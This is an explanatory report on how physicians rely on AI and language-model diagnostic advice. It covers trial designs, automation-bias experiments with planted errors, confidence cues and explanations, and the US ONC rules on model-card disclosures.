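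The Wisconsin trial tested whether showing the score in one case affected later decisions, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu object that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with advice at about half. If that share determines the judge's reliance, changing the order would not reveal an effect.

They also used the trial's data to simulate other designs. When one simulated judge received advice in every case and another in none, instead of each receiving it in half, the estimated effect on decisions changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but very little for white men. The researchers chose the formula for reliance, so these figures indicate only how large the distortion could be. The original trial found little overall effect, so an effect ten times larger could still be small.

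Chen and Oberst's method avoids part of this problem by starting from a trial that randomises groups of users, such as hospitals, so each clinician works with one model or none, much as in ordinary use. If researchers instead reused a trial that randomised patients within each clinician's caseload, their results would reflect how much clinicians rely on a model when they see its advice only some of the time.

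Even when each clinician sees only one model, her reliance may change during the trial. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of advice from algorithms and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They divide the total effect at any point in a trial into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

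The immediate effect is the difference between clinicians getting the advice for the first time and clinicians who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between clinicians who have had the advice all along and those getting it for the first time. Suppose that, six months into a trial, the share of correct decisions is two percentage points higher among long-term users than among clinicians without the model, and six points higher among first-time users. The total effect, which compares long-term users with clinicians without the model, is two points. The immediate effect is six points and the habituation effect is minus four. The total effect alone would make the model look barely useful, when the problem might be alert fatigue or less careful checking.

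Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is measured by comparing clinicians who lose the advice after using it with clinicians who never had it. To measure all these effects, they propose giving some clinicians the advice throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop receiving it at different times.

Their design assumes that the model does not change during the trial, but researchers could adapt it to study an update. They would switch clinicians from the old version to the new one on different, randomly chosen dates and record how often the clinicians followed the outputs that both versions share. On any given date, some clinicians would have used the new version for months, some for days and some not at all. If recent switchers followed the shared outputs as often as clinicians still using the old version, but long-term users followed them more or less often,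 the new version's own reputation would probably explain the difference.

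## Telling physicians how far a language model can be trusted

A hospital can try to correct how much physicians trust a language model by telling them how often it is right or by marking the answers most likely to be wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials in Pakistan in which physicians could consult a language model whose advice sometimes contained planted errors. In the first trial, physicians had no warning about individual errors. In the second, half of them saw a coloured signal next to each recommendation.

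### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case and could also use their usual reference sources.

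Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. The other half got them with deliberate errors in three. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
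| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over six cases, only three of which had errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors could mislead only those who opened the advice, so their loss on the flawed cases was probably nearer 40 points (28 / 0.7).

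The loss was also uneven. Scores had a standard deviation of 19.7 points with unaltered advice and 30.5 with flawed advice. If every physician had lost the same amount on every flawed case, the standard deviation would have risen only to about 23, so some physicians probably lost a great deal on a flawed case while others lost little or nothing.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results don't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The course covered how to evaluate a model's answers in general, so physicians could not have learned from it which three of these six recommendations to doubt.

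### Wrong information or automation bias

Akhtar (2025) preregistered the trial in *Trust or Verify?* and planned to interpret a larger gap between the groups' scores as stronger automation bias. In a published reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the gap shows the effect of wrong information instead. They have a good case, because the scores do not measure whether anyone checked the advice. A physician who compared every recommendation with a textbook would still sometimes accept a plausible error, and might have accepted the same error in a colleague's note.

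Both groups in the trial had access to ChatGPT's advice, but one group received wrong advice on three cases. The gap between the groups therefore combines the loss of correct advice on those cases with any harm the wrong advice did. Comparison with a group that received no advice would separate these effects. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) made such a comparison, between physicians using a language model and physicians using only conventional resources.

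Suppose physicians score 85 on the flawed cases with right advice, 75 with no advice and 57 with wrong advice. Of the 28-point difference between right and wrong advice, 10 points are help that the wrong-advice group didn't receive, and 18 are harm. Wrong information of any kind could have caused that harm.

To settle the dispute, a study would need a control group that reads the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believes that a human colleague wrote them. If this group also scores 57, the belief that the advice came from a machine made no difference, and Zwaan and colleagues are right. If it scores 67, that belief accounts for ten of the 18 points of harm. Jones and colleagues found some sign of such a difference in their fourth experiment, where people sided with a language model more often than with a human adviser. But the human advisers argued in their own words, which may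 have been less persuasive.

Physicians can also accept a colleague's advice without checking it, so a researcher who wants to know whether they skipped the check has to measure checking directly. *Trust or Verify?* gave physicians access to conventional resources, and a similar trial could record which ones each physician opened. The trial could also vary how much work a check takes, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to verify. If placing a link to the relevant guideline beside each recommendation removed most of the harm, unchecked acceptance would be the likely cause.

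If physicians do not check a language model's answers, reminders to check may help. If they check and errors remain, the hospital needs a better model or better evidence about which answers are wrong.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026), tested whether two cues could reduce the loss. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI judged six cases, again with optional recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups got the same recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

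The control group saw the recommendations alone. When a physician in the other group opened a recommendation, she also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, a numerical rating of this particular recommendation and a coloured light. The registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the researchers produced the light. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

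- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical datasets.
- Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant that it was 100%, and the usual warning about AI errors stayed on the screen.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 95% and 40%, the average is 77% and the light is red. If the third model rates it at 70%, the average is 87% and the light is orange. When two models rate it at 95%, the light is red only if the third rates it below 65%.

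*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points, which would hardly matter, to 13.9 points, about as much as the physicians in the first trial lost.

The leading diagnosis counts heavily in this score. Under the scoring rules that Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the most accurate leading diagnosis earns 18 points and a reasonable one earns nine. Each plausible diagnosis on the list and each correct next step earns one. If a physician gives one finding for and one against each of three diagnoses, the maximum is 30 points. A gain of 7.6% would then equal one more fully correct leading diagnosis in about every eight cases.

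The registered aim was to improve scores on the cases with flawed advice. But the abstract reports only one overall difference, which could reflect quite different effects on cases with wrong advice and cases with right advice. Each row of the next table shows a pair of invented effects, one for wrong advice and one for right, that average 7.6 points when half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial.

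| Effect where advice is wrong | Effect where advice is right | Average with 50% wrong | Average with 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +18.2 | −3.0 | +7.6 | −0.9 |
| +10.2 | +5.0 | +7.6 | +5.5 |

In the second row, the lights make physicians doubt some good advice. This does little harm in a trial where many recommendations are wrong, but the lights do more harm than good once fewer than about 14% are wrong. In the third row, the lights also reassure physicians about good advice, and most of the benefit remains in ordinary use. A hospital needs to know which row is closest to the truth before deciding whether to adopt the lights.

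Both groups read the same errors, so the errors cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the trial does not settle the dispute about automation bias, because the lights also gave physicians new evidence. They showed three models' assessments of the recommendation, which would have helped even a physician who already checked everything. A trial could add a third group that always sees an orange light. This would remind physicians to check without indicating what to doubt, so any gain in that group would suggest that they had been checking too little.

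The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so their separate effects are unknown. If the figure was well above 50%, it overstated how good these recommendations were, giving physicians who believed it a reason to accept the errors. The lights therefore probably accounted for most of the combined effect. The figure could still have helped a physician who had thought ChatGPT was almost never wrong.

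### Whether a hospital could produce the lights

A hospital could produce the lights without knowing the right diagnosis, which Jabbour and colleagues needed to choose which predictions to withhold. It could send each recommendation, with the patient's details, to three models and average their ratings before the physician opened the recommendation.

Real errors would probably be harder to catch than planted ones. When researchers insert an error into ChatGPT's recommendation, GPT-5.1 rates a text that it would probably not have written. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, GPT-5.1 may well make the same mistake and so rate the recommendation highly. The other two models may also make that mistake if they were trained on similar data.

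A fair test would collect mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own and count how many get a red light. The rest are dangerous because a physician may be more inclined to accept a wrong diagnosis with a green light than one with no light. The researchers planned to compare the effects of the different colours, which could show how much the lights reassure physicians.

Red lights would also be wrong more often on a ward than in the trial, because a smaller share of the recommendations would be wrong. Suppose the light is red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, 90% of red lights mark a real error, but if one in ten is wrong, only half do. Physicians could then lose interest in red lights, as ward staff do in sepsis alerts that are mostly false.

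A physician should sometimes follow advice that gets a red light. The colour depends on how the recommendation compares with ChatGPT's average, but she needs to know how it compares with her own judgement. With a benchmark accuracy of 85%, a recommendation that has an 80% chance of being right gets a red light if the models rate it correctly. A physician who would be right 70% of the time on her own should still follow it unless her own check turns up a reason not to.

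The benchmark is also limited as a threshold because standard datasets may contain easier or tidier cases than a hospital's own patients, and ChatGPT's accuracy on those datasets changes whenever its developer replaces the model. After each update, the hospital would have to recalculate the threshold and check that the three raters still recognised errors.

### Confidence, explanations and training data

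Showing the model's own confidence is simpler than consulting three others. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than stated accuracy or confidence did. A physician who rarely learns the right answer can seldom observe the model's accuracy, so a confidence figure might influence her more. The figure would help her only if it was a good guide to whether the model was right. Participants in the betting game lost faith in such a figure after five errors made with high confidence.

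Some developers add explanations in the hope that physicians will trust the model more. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that explains its diagnoses of melanomas and moles in terms dermatologists use. Dermatologists trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their own diagnoses. Explanations would improve physicians' judgement of the system if they raised trust in its correct diagnoses and lowered trust in its wrong ones, but average trust can rise without either the physicians or the system getting better at telling the two apart.

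Developers can also describe the patients in the training data, so that physicians can judge whether the model suits their own patients. The 32 physicians in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* chose between two treatments for a 62-year-old man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They saw 12 versions of this patient, which differed in general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk. For each version, they chose a treatment after seeing the results of a simulated clinical trial, again after seeing a simulated model's predictions for that patient, and again after seeing information about the model's quality.

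The clinical trial always favoured the same treatment. Physicians were more confident when the model also favoured that treatment than with the trial results alone, but most moved towards a different treatment when the model supported it. Reading about the model's training and validation made them rate it as more reliable, though they were largely unable to describe how its developers had validated it.

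In four of the 12 versions, the man had kidney disease, and the model's training data included no similar patients. He was also too unfit for the clinical trial in all four. Neither source of evidence covered him, so a physician who followed the model in these versions was not clearly making a mistake. A better test would include a patient who fits the clinical trial but not the model's training data. Physicians who understood the disclosure should then go back to the trial results.

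A display could also compare the patient's case with the training data for the physician. The skin-lesion model that Ventura and colleagues used gives each image a reliability score from 0 to 100, based on how well the image fits what the model learned from its training images. One image had a melanoma score of 98, which looks decisive, but a reliability score of only 11. A physician who saw both scores would know to be careful with this image, without having to read a description of the training set and work out whether it covers patients like hers.

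The score comes from comparing how the model internally processes a new image with how it processes the training images. The developer can do this, but a hospital that uses ChatGPT can't see the model's internal processing or its training data. The three-model ratings in Pakistan need only the finished recommendation, which makes them easier to produce but probably less able to detect a weakness that all three models share.

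### Warnings and example failures

Ventura and colleagues tested what to tell people before they use a model. Their 418 participants were lay people from a representative British sample. For each of 15 skin images, participants rated how much they trusted the model's prediction and how trustworthy and accurate they thought it was.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples. Three others each had two example predictions, which were both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last had one of each and included a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could change the prediction a great deal, even though the lesion was the same.

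Only the warning had a reliable effect on how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the model's performance. A warning that lowers all ratings makes them more accurate among people who overrate the model but less accurate among people who underrate it. A warning can help more when it describes a problem that users can recognise in a given case. Someone who knows that the model does worse on blurred images can look for blur, whereas "this model may make mistakes" applies equally to every image.

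The set of 15 images a participant saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Participants also did not get better at judging the model as they went through the images. The researchers did not show them the right diagnoses, so this result fits the experiments in which people without feedback followed good and bad assistants equally often.

Two examples are very few, and these showed high and low confidence rather than successes and failures. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues have proposed a fuller kind of training, in which users work through a small set of cases with the model's help and form their own rules for when to defer to it. An algorithm picks cases that together show where the model is and isn't reliable. In a question-answering experiment, online workers who had drawn the right lessons from the cases did better.

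Choosing the examples matters because errors are rare in a random sample. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 random examples contain no errors, and physicians would see only correct answers, as they did in the first ten cases of the mammogram experiment. A trainer who picks ten successes and ten failures avoids this, but may leave physicians thinking that the model is wrong half the time, so she should also tell them how common each kind of error is in practice. What physicians learn from the examples stops being reliable once an update changes where the model makes errors.

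This is more specific than the 20-hour course in Pakistan, and nobody has tested it on physicians who use a language model for diagnosis. A developer would first have to find types of cases where the model consistently fails. If its errors are scattered across all types of patients, physicians can't learn from examples where to expect them, and a signal for each case is better.

### What American developers must tell hospitals

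Often only the company that built a model has the figures a physician would need, so what hospitals learn depends partly on the law. In the United States, the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification criteria for health-record software. Certified software supports care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

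ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) revised the criteria for decision support. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers must provide detailed "source attributes" for predictive tools they supply as part of certified software. ONC also calls these requirements the AI model card. They were meant to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information for assessing a tool's fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety.

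Subgroup accuracy falls under fairness, which can only be assessed by comparing groups of patients. But a comparison by sex or race would not tell a physician how accurate the model is after surgery or in patients with kidney disease. The requirement is also limited to tools supplied with certified software, so a physician who opens a general chatbot in another window gets no model card under it.

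ONC is now withdrawing the requirement. It proposed to do so in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5, and published the final version on 28 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But it still removes all source-attribute requirements for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). From 28 December 2026, when the rule takes effect, the certification criterion for decision support will not require developers to tell hospitals how accurate a model is for any group of patients.

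Developers may still have other duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, any applicable Food and Drug Administration requirements, and anti-discrimination laws. None of these is a general substitute for a model card with every predictive tool in certified software.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The oncology experiment gives this argument some support, because physicians who had just read about a model's validation could hardly describe it. But the experiment tested only descriptions of training and validation. The benefit of accuracy figures for each patient group is still untested.

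Hospitals can also use subgroup figures to decide whether to buy a model, where to set its threshold and which patients to switch it off for, without a busy physician having to read a model card. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

Hospitals that want these figures after December can ask for them in their contracts. They would also need the number of patients behind each figure. A contract could also require the developer to supply new figures with every update, including the cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
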